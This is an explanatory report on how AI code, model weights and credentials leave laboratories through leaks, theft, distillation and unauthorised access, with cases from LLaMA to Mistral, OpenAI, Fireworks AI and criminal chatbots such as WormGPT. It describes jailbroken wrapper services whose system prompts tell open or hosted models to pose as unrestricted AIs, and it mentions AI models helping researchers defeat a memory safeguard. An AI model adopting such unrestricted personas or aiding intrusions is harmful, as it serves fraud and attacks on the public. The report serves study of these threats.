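# How AI research code leaks or is published, and how criminals, armed forces and surveillance agencies reuse it

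## What can leave a laboratory, and what a recipient can do with it

AI research code is the software used to build, train, test and run artificial intelligence systems. Companies, universities and state institutes write it, and they publish much of it so that other researchers can check the work and build on it. Other copies get out by accident or theft. Anyone who has a copy can duplicate it for almost nothing, and the maker has little control over whether it reaches a student, a rival company, a fraudster, an army or a police force.

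How much a recipient gains depends on what got out. The kind of AI model behind chatbots consists of source code and weights. The source code is the human-readable program that lays out the model's network of calculations (its architecture), and the weights are the numbers, learned in training, that those calculations use. A language model run from the code without the trained weights produces gibberish, and the weights without the code are just a very long list of numbers.

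### From a paper to a password

A research paper describes a method in words and formulas, and the reader has to supply the engineers to write the program, the data to train on and the computers to train with. But ideas can be passed on in few words, so they spread easily. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 specialists in AI and security for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Some of them said that the transformer, the network design underlying today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The study also finds that a stolen training recipe is of little use to someone without the computers, data and staff to carry it out, although that person could still sell it to somebody better equipped.

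To use the source code of an ordinary program, a recipient needs only a computer and the skill to install it. Training code, which turns data into weights, also requires the data and often a large number of processors. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained a language model with 65 billion parameters (learned numbers). The training took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors, and would have taken nearly 118 years on one. A person who obtains only the training code therefore still lacks what is needed to produce the model. What a recipient can do with code from smaller research fields also depends largely on the model, data and machines that go with it. This includes code for "consciousness-like" systems, which have features that some scientific theories link to consciousness (the term does not imply that they are conscious).

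The text used to train LLaMA came to about 4.7 terabytes, all from public sources, so a thief who copied it would mostly have saved the work of collecting and filtering it. A small, carefully chosen dataset can be more useful. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) found in *QLoRA* that 9,000 good examples made a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a larger collection. A recipient would still need a model to train on such a dataset.

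Weights are different because whoever obtains them avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect weights, identified only two other things a holder needs: computing power and the model's architecture. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the holder might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. A holder who runs the model on private machines also escapes the maker's monitoring.

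An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other programs. The agent harness is the program around the model. It gives the model a task, carries out the action the model selects, feeds back the result, keeps notes and repeats. Harnesses are ordinary software, and many would run on a laptop. They do nothing without a model, so the recipient needs either weights and a machine large enough to run them or an account with a company that sells access to a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses among the cheap techniques that could let small teams get more out of publicly available models.

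Access credentials, meaning passwords or the keys that identify a customer to a company's servers, are the easiest to use because the recipient needs only an internet connection. A stolen customer key lets the recipient use the model at somebody else's expense, while a stolen employee login may give access to code and weights. RAND's 2024 study sorted 38 ways of reaching model weights into nine categories, one of which is the compromise of existing credentials, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary of the study by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

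Credentials are therefore the quickest to use, followed closely by weights, while papers take much longer. The quickest things to use also tend to stay useful for the shortest time. A company can cancel a key within minutes of noticing the misuse. Strangers who have copied weights can keep them, but the weights go out of date as better models appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some training methods are more valuable than any single model, because a method can improve every model its holder builds afterwards. The harm a release adds also depends on what people could already do. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk, and it is small for a new harness if ten published harnesses do the same job.

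### How large a model is

Take a model with 65 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits. Eight bits make a byte, so the file takes up

$$65 \times 10^9 \times \frac{16}{8} = 130 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} = 130 \text{ GB}.$$

At 4 bits per parameter, the file shrinks from 130 GB to 32.5 GB. A one-terabyte portable drive can hold seven copies of the larger file.

This shrinking is called quantisation. A program splits the weights into small blocks, rescales each block by its largest absolute value and rounds every weight to one of the 16 values that 4 bits can express. It stores the scaling constant with the block so that it can undo the rescaling later. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, so real files are somewhat larger than 4 bits per weight would give. The *quantize* documentation page for llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary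 computers, lists 120 GB for the original 65-billion-parameter model (probably counting a gigabyte as 2<sup>30</sup> bytes) and 38.5 GB for the 4-bit version. Rounding makes the model's predictions only slightly worse. In an older measurement on the same page, for a model with 13 billion parameters, perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.25 to 5.39.

Models have grown much larger since, but they still fit on a pocket-sized drive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download as 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Running such a model is harder than storing it, because the machine should hold all the weights in working memory. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's description page, *Kimi K3*. That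 reduces the calculation but not the memory, since different tokens use different parameters. Muse Spark Open, an 800-billion-parameter model from Meta, needs a terabyte of memory, which four Apple desktop machines can supply for roughly $38,000, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026). A police force or an organised gang could afford to buy those machines, while most hobbyists could only rent hardware.

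The size of the weights gives some protection while they are still inside the laboratory. RAND assumed in its 2024 study that terabytes of data are easier to monitor, and so harder to copy unnoticed, than an architecture that an engineer can memorize.

Adapting a model used to demand far more equipment than running one. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, took more than 780 GB of processor memory for a 65-billion-parameter model. That is 12 bytes per parameter, against 2 for storage, because the training program also tracks how each parameter should change. Dettmers and colleagues got the requirement under 48 GB, and their largest model trained for 24 hours on one professional graphics processor. They quantised the weights to 4 bits, froze them, and trained only a small add-on called an adapter. A layer of the network multiplies its input $x$ by a table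 of weights $W$. The adapter in effect adds a correction to that table, so the layer's output becomes

$$y = x\,(W + s\,AB),$$

where $s$ is a fixed scaling number and training changes only the narrow tables $A$ and $B$. For a square table 8,192 wide, $W$ holds 67 million numbers. Two adapter tables with an inner width of 16 hold about 262,000 between them, or 0.4% as many.

That is one processor-day, compared with about 43,000 for training LLaMA. The comparison is rough because the processors differ, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The quality of the result is less certain. Dettmers and colleagues reported that their best chatbot reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's level on one test, but in the same paper they called such chatbot tests untrustworthy.

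### Five ways out

Imagine a laboratory called Alder with a language model called Heron.

Open release means that the maker publishes something deliberately. When Alder posts Heron's weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, Heron becomes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes openness as a gradient and notes that developers rarely publish the training data and training code along with the weights. Licences often set conditions. Someone who builds on Heron in breach of its licence, or on Alder's code without any permission, is an unauthorised developer.

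A leak makes code or weights available against the maker's wishes, by accident or through someone who had access. For example, an Alder engineer forgets to remove the internal source files before publishing a software update. LLaMA's weights and the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming work, became public through leaks. Theft requires an intrusion or an insider acting unlawfully, as when an intruder logs in with an Alder employee's password and copies Heron's weights. A leak can be hard to distinguish from an insider's theft, and the difference may depend on what the insider was entitled to do.

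Alder might instead keep the weights on its own servers and let approved users run the model there, an arrangement called vetted access. If Alder approves a security company and an employee of that company uses Heron to break into a competitor's network, that is misuse of granted access. Only Heron's answers have left Alder, and Alder can close the account.

A model can also be distilled through its answers. A rival opens hundreds of customer accounts, asks Heron two million questions and trains its own model on the replies. The resulting model imitates some of Heron's ability, but the rival has copied no code or weights, and a search of its computers would find none of Alder's files.

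### "Dual-use" and "dark web"

In everyday speech, a technology is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A program that finds security holes, for example, helps defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. Export law uses a narrower definition. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of Regulation 2021/821 on the European Union's legal website, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, "that can be used for both civil and military purposes". A voice-cloning tool useful to film studios and fraudsters is dual-use in the everyday sense, but its use in fraud does not by itself make it dual-use in law. The regulation requires an export licence for the dual-use items on its list, and for unlisted ones in certain cases, such as when somebody intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its definition of an exporter includes a researcher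 who sends a controlled item abroad electronically or carries it there in person.

A criminal forum is an online board where people trade illegal goods and services, such as stolen passwords or malicious programs. Underground marketplaces now sell pre-packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on a scientific report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. News reports often place this trade on the "dark web", which strictly means sites that can be reached only through anonymising software such as Tor. Many criminal forums are on the ordinary web behind a registration page, and sellers also advertise in messaging apps. An item reported as sold on the dark web may therefore have been easy to find, and it may not work.

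### Four steps, and who can see them

Laboratory code comes to be used in a crime, a weapon or a surveillance system in four steps. First, it leaves the laboratory. Then people copy, share or sell it. Next, somebody adapts it, perhaps by fine-tuning the weights or connecting a harness to a different model, or perhaps only by configuring it for a new task. Finally, somebody uses it. Different observers see different steps.

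| Evidence | Leaving | Circulating | Being adapted | Being used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of a leak | Yes | Early copies | Rarely | Rarely |
| Download and upload counts | Open releases | Public sites only | Published versions only | No |
| Monitoring of criminal forums | Rarely | Yes, as offers | Sellers' claims | Rarely |
| Investigations of attacks | Rarely | Rarely | If files survive | Yes |
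| Procurement records | No | No | Sometimes, in specifications | Purchase only |
| Captured weapons | No | No | If the software is readable | Yes |
| Patents | No | No | As a design | No |
| Experiments | No | No | Shows what is possible | Shows what is possible |

Theory has no row because it observes none of the steps; it predicts what publication should do to them.

Counts from hosting sites are seriously incomplete. In September 2025, models built on Chinese originals made up 63% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. They warn that no central source has complete data, because people can run open models on any adequate machine. If a gang fine-tunes a model on its own computer and never uploads the result, that model does not appear in the 63% or in any other count. People with something to hide leave the fewest records, so a blank in the table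 is weak evidence that nothing happened.

Separate reports can fill such blanks only if a trace carries over from one step to the next, such as a matching file fingerprint, a distinctive stretch of code or a server log. Suppose Heron's weights leak in March, a forum seller offers "Heron Unlocked" in May, and in July the police find a fraud that relied on AI-written messages. All three reports may be true and still describe unrelated events. The seller may be reselling access to some other model under Heron's name, and the fraudster may have used a commercial chatbot. A case counts as the full sequence only if the evidence documents all four steps for the same code.

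## Reported cases of code and models leaving AI companies

### LLaMA, 2023

LLaMA is the best-documented leaked model because most people who reused it did so publicly. Meta announced it in four sizes on 24 February 2023. It published the code for running the model and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta had checked applicants' identities, but that did nothing to stop an approved researcher from passing the files on, and nobody has publicly established who leaked them.

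The 4chan post linked to a BitTorrent download of LLaMA. BitTorrent users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central copy to delete. A week later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published the first version of llama.cpp, which ran the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop.

Meta sent takedown notices to Hugging Face and to GitHub, the main site for storing and sharing source code. Such notices remove files from a company's servers but not from private disks. In July 2023 Meta dropped the restriction that the leak had broken and published the successor model, Llama 2, for anyone to download, under a licence that allows most commercial use.

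People adapted LLaMA almost at once. In mid-March 2023 a Stanford group published Alpaca, which it had made for less than $600 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. But a university group could get the weights from Meta, so Alpaca is not evidence that anyone needed the leak. Chinese military researchers built a chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama model, but it is also unclear whether they needed the leak. The leaked and official files were the same, so nobody can tell from a finished model which copy its maker used. In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak and warned of fraud, spam and malware, but no public investigation has traced a particular crime to the leaked copy.

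### Claude Code, March 2026

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, but no model weights. Claude Code is a harness for programming work that lets a Claude model edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public library of software packages, in a compressed form that is hard for people to read. That day's update included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. Anyone could use it to recover about 512,000 lines of source code. Anthropic attributed the mistake to human error in packaging and said that no customer data or credentials were exposed.

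A security researcher pointed out the file on X the same day, and thousands of copies soon appeared on GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the package and sent GitHub a copyright notice. GitHub then disabled about 8,100 repositories (a repository is a project's code together with its history), including many that held only material Anthropic had published itself. Anthropic called the broad takedown an accident and narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 copies of it. By then programmers were rewriting the harness in other languages, using AI models to write much of the code. Copyright protects a program's text but not its ideas, so a company has more trouble removing a rewrite than a copy.

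The rewrites are documented cases of reuse, at least of the design. Criminals mostly reused the name. They put up pages offering the "leaked Claude Code" to people looking for it, and the download installed a program that steals passwords. This trick needed none of Anthropic's code. The leaked code itself probably added little risk, because OpenAI and Google had already published the source of their own competing harnesses.

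### Mistral, May and September 2026

The closest case to laboratory code being offered for sale on a criminal forum involves Mistral AI, a French company that publishes some of its models and keeps others closed. The sellers, a group calling itself TeamPCP, appeared in late 2025 and specialise in supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder hides malicious code in a component that other programmers install. The hidden code steals those programmers' credentials, which the group uses to tamper with the programmers' own software, and the cycle repeats. A worm called Mini Shai-Hulud automated part of the work, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026).

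In Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido says that the group made the worm by cloning an earlier one by unknown authors. He thought the group's strength was quickly turning other people's published exploits and research into working attacks, and did not consider it especially sophisticated.

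On 11 May 2026 the worm reached Mistral through TanStack, a free toolkit for building web pages. It infected a developer's device, and malicious versions of Mistral's SDK packages went online. Customers use the SDK to connect their own programs to Mistral's models. The npm versions stayed up for 188 minutes, according to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*. According to Mistral's security advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), the npm versions did no damage because they called a file that did not exist, but the Python version worked and harvested credentials from Linux machines.

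The intruders also copied private repositories. Clubic reported that they told the website French Breaches they had to hurry before Mistral noticed and revoked the keys. Within days, an account using TeamPCP's name advertised about 450 repositories, roughly 5 GB, for $25,000. According to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, the sellers would accept only one buyer and would otherwise publish the files for free within a week. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that they would take offers and invited Mistral to bid. Their post listed repository names but included no sample files.

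Mistral's account varied with the audience.

| | TeamPCP's offer | Mistral's advisory | Mistral's statements to reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the intruders reached | About 450 private repositories | One developer's device, with no impact on "global infrastructure" | A code-management system and some non-core repositories |
| What the files are for | Training, fine-tuning, testing and running models | Not mentioned | Not core code |
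| Customers and research | Names of client projects among the repositories | Not mentioned | Hosted services, user data and research environments untouched |

The two columns from Mistral are compatible if "infrastructure" means the servers that run its models and customer services. But a customer who read only the advisory would not learn that anyone had copied private code. Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May, a day or two after the offer appeared, and left the repositories out of the final text.

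The value of the files is harder to judge. "Core" is Mistral's own label, and some of the names on the list suggest code for running and fine-tuning models. However, Mistral has long published packages with almost the same names, so the private repositories may be working versions of code that is largely public. The archive is also too small to contain a large model. At 4 bits per parameter, 5 GB would hold at most about 10 billion parameters. According to Clubic, a Mistral spokesperson told French reporters that the one extract the attackers produced contained server code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing. A competitor or an intruder might find that useful, but it would not help anyone train a model.

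The deadline passed around 19 or 20 May. No public report establishes that anyone bought the files or that TeamPCP carried out its threat to publish them. Austin Larsen, a researcher at Google, estimated that the group made only a few tens of thousands of dollars from its whole campaign, Mon Guide Finance reported. Australian police have charged one alleged member with dealing in proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more, but that sum may include other income. To earn more, TeamPCP gave other groups access to its stolen data in return for a share of the ransoms, but one of them, ShinyHunters, did not pay TeamPCP its share. If Mistral's repositories were part of that arrangement, several groups may hold copies even if no one bought them.

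The code came up for sale again in September, on the 16th according to TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* and on the 17th according to Baba Aissa (2026) in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*. The seller, whose account was less than a month old, claimed to have broken into Mistral a second time and to be offering its full source code. Mistral replied that it had found no evidence of a new intrusion, but did not say whether the files were genuine.

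The September seller was more likely reselling the May files than offering files from a second breach. At least four repository names appear in both TeamPCP's May list and the seller's file listing, and nobody has produced a file created after the May attack. According to TechRadar, files or changes dated after 12 May, or passwords that still worked after Mistral's clean-up, would support the claim of a second breach. Checking for these would mean paying the seller, who may have nothing to deliver. The name TeamPCP does not help establish who holds the files, because Larsen called the group "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" in KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026). Police had arrested two alleged members on 26 August, so if the September files were real, someone still free had a copy.

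Mistral could remove the poisoned packages but could not retrieve the repositories. Google, however, was able to act on the credentials TeamPCP had stolen, because one of its analysts had joined the group under cover in March and could see the server where it kept them, according to Mon Guide Finance. Google passed the details to Amazon, Microsoft and other providers, which could cancel the credentials, and then sent several hundred warnings to victims.

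Nobody has publicly connected an attack, a product or a model to Mistral's files. The evidence therefore covers only the first two of the four steps, leaving and circulating, and for the second it shows only that someone offered the files.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Outsiders can also use a restricted model without copying it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but let only selected organisations use it, because the model was good at finding and exploiting security holes. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that members of a private chat group had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems. The group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of earlier addresses.

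They reportedly found clues to that pattern in data stolen from Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. Mon Guide Finance lists Mercor among the later victims of TeamPCP's attacks. If both reports are right, an attack on a free software component in March helped a group of enthusiasts reach one of the most closely guarded models in the world in April, a route that a security team watching only its own servers would have had trouble foreseeing.

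Only the model's answers left Anthropic, and access seems to have stayed within a small group. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign of activity beyond the contractor's environment. It could also close the access route. The users told Bloomberg that they had tried ordinary tasks and avoided hacking. Anthropic can check this against its logs if it keeps them, but outsiders have to rely on the users' account.

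### OpenAI's repositories and Fireworks AI, 2026

The worm that reached Mistral in May also infected the systems of two OpenAI employees. The employees had access to what OpenAI called a limited set of internal source-code repositories, and the intruders obtained credentials for some other repositories, according to CNews' *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (2026). OpenAI replaced the affected security certificates and told users to update its Mac applications. It knew of no new attack that had used the credentials.

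Some weeks later, three researchers from Hacktron, a security start-up, got much further, as Deutscher (2026) describes in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. OpenAI's user forum processed uploaded pictures with a free tool, libheif, and still had a flaw that libheif's developers had fixed about a year earlier. The researchers wrote an attack with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, which worked on their own copy of the forum but failed against OpenAI's, where a safeguard scatters program data to random places in memory. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, found a way around the safeguard.

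Inside the forum, they found a configuration error in the login system that OpenAI's staff used for both the forum and sensitive internal systems. They reported it to OpenAI about three hours after breaking into the forum, then took over an employee's account to see how far the problem went. The account gave them access to OpenAI's private code on GitHub. People who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* said the repository held the company's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours of the warning.

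The case became public on 18 September, but the break-in happened in the summer. Deutscher dates it to 23 and 24 June and says Opus 5 was released on the second day. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, so the break-in probably took place a month later than the article says. No copy of the code is known to be in circulation. Unlike Hacktron, a thief with the same access would have had every reason to keep quiet. Only OpenAI's logs could show whether anyone else used the flaw first.

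Model weights left Fireworks AI, a company that runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, in October 2026. Intruders broke in twice that month. Early in the month they used an employee's credentials to get into internal systems and copy customer data, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. On 23 and 24 October someone came in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. This second intruder reached tens of thousands of files, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. Fireworks listed billing records, datasets and the weights of some customers' models among the exposed data. Since Fireworks runs open models, the customers' models were probably fine-tuned versions of these. A thief could have downloaded the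 original models for free, so the loss is the customers' additions and any private data they trained on.

Fireworks revoked and replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and improved its monitoring. These steps cannot recover stolen weights, and the company has not said publicly whose models the intruders took or how many. The figures for drivers' licences are far more exact because American states require companies to report the theft of personal data. Notices to state authorities put the number of affected Uber drivers at 2,567 in Massachusetts, 3,430 in South Carolina and 1,873 in Rhode Island. Owners of stolen models have no similar list to check.

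Unlike in the Mistral case, someone is documented to have reused stolen material, though it was credentials and not a model. The attack on Cursor, a programming-tool company, began when the intruder obtained an access key that Cursor had given Fireworks. The intruder then used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious extension, the Russian business magazine Инк reported. On 1 November, about a week after the second breach, Cursor blocked the last activity it saw. Fireworks thinks that the intruders wanted money and may have planned to sell model use to third parties at its expense, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. Stolen weights are less convenient for that business, because the seller has to provide the computers. No public report describes anyone running the stolen models.

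### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Court cases give firmer evidence than forum posts, since prosecutors have to prove who took what. The clearest case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. He had taken confidential material about Google's AI data centres, including details of its specialised chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. The Justice Department did not accuse him of taking model weights.

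Ding was authorised to see the material. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, according to the indictment, he copied text from Google's source files into the Notes program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The copies no longer looked like source code, and Google's monitoring did not detect them at the time. As the investigation continued, the published number of files rose from more than 500 in the first indictment, in March 2024, to more than 1,000 in a second one a year later.

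During those months Ding was also negotiating a job with one Chinese technology company and founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Google learned near the end of 2023 that he had presented his company at an investors' event in Beijing. It then cut off his access and searched his network history. The FBI searched his home, but seizing devices and freezing accounts cannot rule out other copies.

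The verdict established that Ding took the secrets and meant to benefit China, but not whether anyone else ever used them. The offence does not require such use, and prosecutors did not present a working Chinese supercomputer built from Google's files. The evidence in this case for the later steps is a sales pitch, roughly like the forum posts about Mistral.

### Distillation campaigns

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in by training another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2026 it repeated the accusation to a committee of the US House of Representatives and also accused DeepSeek of disguising where its requests came from.

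The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a month. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, payment data, request data and information from other firms. It says details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff.

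Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The DeepSeek figure attracted some scepticism, since 150,000 answers are few compared with a modern model's training data. But Dettmers and colleagues found that a small set of well-chosen examples can beat a far larger one, so the number of answers is a poor measure of their value, which depends on the questions asked. Anthropic says the questions concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use, the abilities its customers pay most for.

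A model's maker can close accounts, refuse suspicious requests and share warnings with other companies to stop a campaign. Anthropic did all three, and says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within a day. A maker cannot take back answers that have already been collected, just as it cannot take back copied weights.

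Outsiders can hardly check the accusation of reuse. Anthropic published totals but not the underlying logs. A resemblance between two models' answers is weak evidence, because chatbot-written text is now all over the web and any company that trains on web text absorbs some of it. The accusers also compete with the accused, and at the time they were asking the US government for stricter controls on exports to China. The claims could still be true. Network logs and payment records are the right kind of evidence, and a court or an independent auditor could test them.

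### Thefts that nobody reports, and offers that nobody can check

All of these cases became known because someone involved drew attention to them. An anonymous user posted LLaMA, TeamPCP advertised, Hacktron reported its own break-in, and Ding appeared on stage in Beijing. An intelligence service that copied a laboratory's weights would not reveal it in these ways, and neither would a rival company that hired an engineer who remembered the work. Ding's copying went unnoticed for more than a year at a company with one of the largest security teams in the industry, and for part of that time another employee was scanning his badge while he was in China. We therefore cannot estimate the rate of theft from the number of known cases, which over-represent people who wanted attention or money.

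Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, but they do not always inflate their figures by much. When TeamPCP offered GitHub's internal code for sale in May 2026, it claimed to have nearly 4,000 repositories. GitHub's investigation found about 3,800, according to Jacobs in *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale*, so the group's count was about 5% too high. Sellers can more easily exaggerate with phrases such as "full source code", which a buyer cannot check before paying. Even an accurate count of Mistral's repositories would reveal little about whether they contain anything that a competent engineer could not write in a month.

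Companies tend to understate breaches, sometimes in good faith. Fireworks told the software company Notion on 2 November that someone had broken into Fireworks' systems, and the first assessment was that only synthetic test data had leaked. Four days later Fireworks warned that real records might be involved, and on 8 November the companies confirmed that the intruders had customers' chat transcripts, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Most news coverage of a breach appears in the first few days, when the victim knows least. Mistral closed its investigation three days after the attack.

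## What monitoring of criminal forums shows

The public learned of the theft of Mistral's repositories because the thieves advertised them. Security companies and universities collect thousands of such advertisements, and their archives are the best evidence of what circulates among criminals. The archives show a busy trade in access to AI models, but only a few of the offers involve code that a laboratory had tried to keep private.

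### How researchers study the trade

Most studies start from a large collection of posts. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used CrimeBB, a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from criminal forums. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 matching discussion threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. A program grouped the threads by topic, and two researchers read and analysed 3,203 of them.

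Reading the threads matters because a keyword match is weak evidence of what a thread is about. Hughes and colleagues also had a language model sort the threads, and it put 97.3% of them outside its categories for AI-assisted programming and hacking. About a fifth of the threads it selected had nothing to do with the subject, and its more specific labels were nearly always wrong. Forum members also discuss many things other than crime. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026), a study of a forum with nearly 300,000 users, found explicit crime-related content in about a quarter of opening posts. The number of forum posts that mention AI is therefore a poor measure of the number of crimes.

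Some researchers also try to buy the services they find advertised. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which is peer-reviewed, was the first systematic study of this kind. The researchers went through 13,353 listings from nine forums and marketplaces, dating from November 2022 to October 2023, and found 25 that advertised language models for crime. Eleven sellers had posted them, offering 14 services. The study's headline figure of 212 also includes 198 free chatbots that people had set up on two public websites. The researchers bought seven of the 14 services and got two more as free samples. One seller became suspicious and refused to deal with them. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT took their payments and never provided access.

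A researcher with access to a working service can test what it will write, watch the data it exchanges with other servers, and try to read its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the customer types anything. Asking a chatbot which model it runs on gives weak evidence, since models often get this wrong and a seller can instruct them to give a false answer. Source code is much better evidence. Two of the services that Lin and colleagues examined came as source code, which named the OpenAI models that the programs called. Occasionally an entire service leaks, and researchers can see its software and customer records.

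### WormGPT

WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot, began as a real product. A programmer using the name "Last" announced it on Hack Forums in March 2023 and opened it to customers in June. According to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, a report by Simonovich (2025) for the network-security company Cato Networks, it ran on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had openly released in 2021, so its creator didn't need to steal a model. The creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on confidential data about malware, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

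A subscription cost roughly €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation about €5,000. Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that received payments for WormGPT and put the revenue at $28,325 in just under two months. The true figure is probably nearer $10,000. They valued 0.2414 bitcoin at $26,783 and 2.4116 ether at $1,542, but these amounts look like the prices of one whole bitcoin and one whole ether in the autumn of 2023. Multiplying the holdings by those prices gives

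$$0.2414 \times 26{,}783 + 2.4116 \times 1{,}542 \approx 10{,}200 \text{ dollars}.$$

This also fits the price list better. The 57 ether payments would average about $65, close to the cheapest monthly subscription, instead of $27.

On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs published the identity of WormGPT's creator. WormGPT closed the same day, and its makers blamed the publicity. Other sellers then reused the name. On BreachForums, an account called "xzin0vich" advertised a new WormGPT in October 2024, and one called "keanu" advertised another in February 2025. Both ran through the messaging app Telegram.

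Simonovich got access to both versions and extracted their system prompts. Keanu's version was a wrapper, a thin program that passes the customer's questions to somebody else's model. The model was Grok, which xAI runs on its own servers. The other version's instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, and the chatbot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design. The instructions are better evidence than those details, which are public, because the seller wrote the instructions for the model while trying to present the product to customers as WormGPT.

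The version that uses xAI's model is easier to stop than the one that uses Mixtral. Simonovich told the news site The Record that xAI could look for the wrapper's instructions in its traffic and cancel the keys, although the seller could come back with new ones. Anyone can run Mixtral on a private machine, where Mistral can't cut off access. Neither company answered requests for comment, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*.

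Unit 42 described another version, WormGPT 4, which went on sale around September 2025 for $50 a month, or $220 for lifetime access and the full source code. The lifetime price is less than five months' subscription, so the seller may have needed cash quickly or not expected the service to last.

The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg examined the leaked source code of a service that was selling what it called hacker AI. They found an ordinary open-weight model from Mistral, with a system prompt that told the model to pose as an AI without restrictions, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*. The advertised features included automatic scanning of other people's computers and viruses that rewrite their own code, but neither existed. The service mostly retold publicly available articles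 about security.

The newspaper Vedomosti identifies the service as WormGPT and its model as Mistral-7B. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 4 GB and runs on an ordinary laptop. Even so, more than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. Oleg Skulkin of the security company BI.ZONE told Vedomosti that most customers for such services are beginners, who don't have to set up a model themselves. Nikita Pryamukhin, a malware analyst at the security company Solar, said that some may not know free models exist and that a buyer who feels cheated is unlikely to go to the police.

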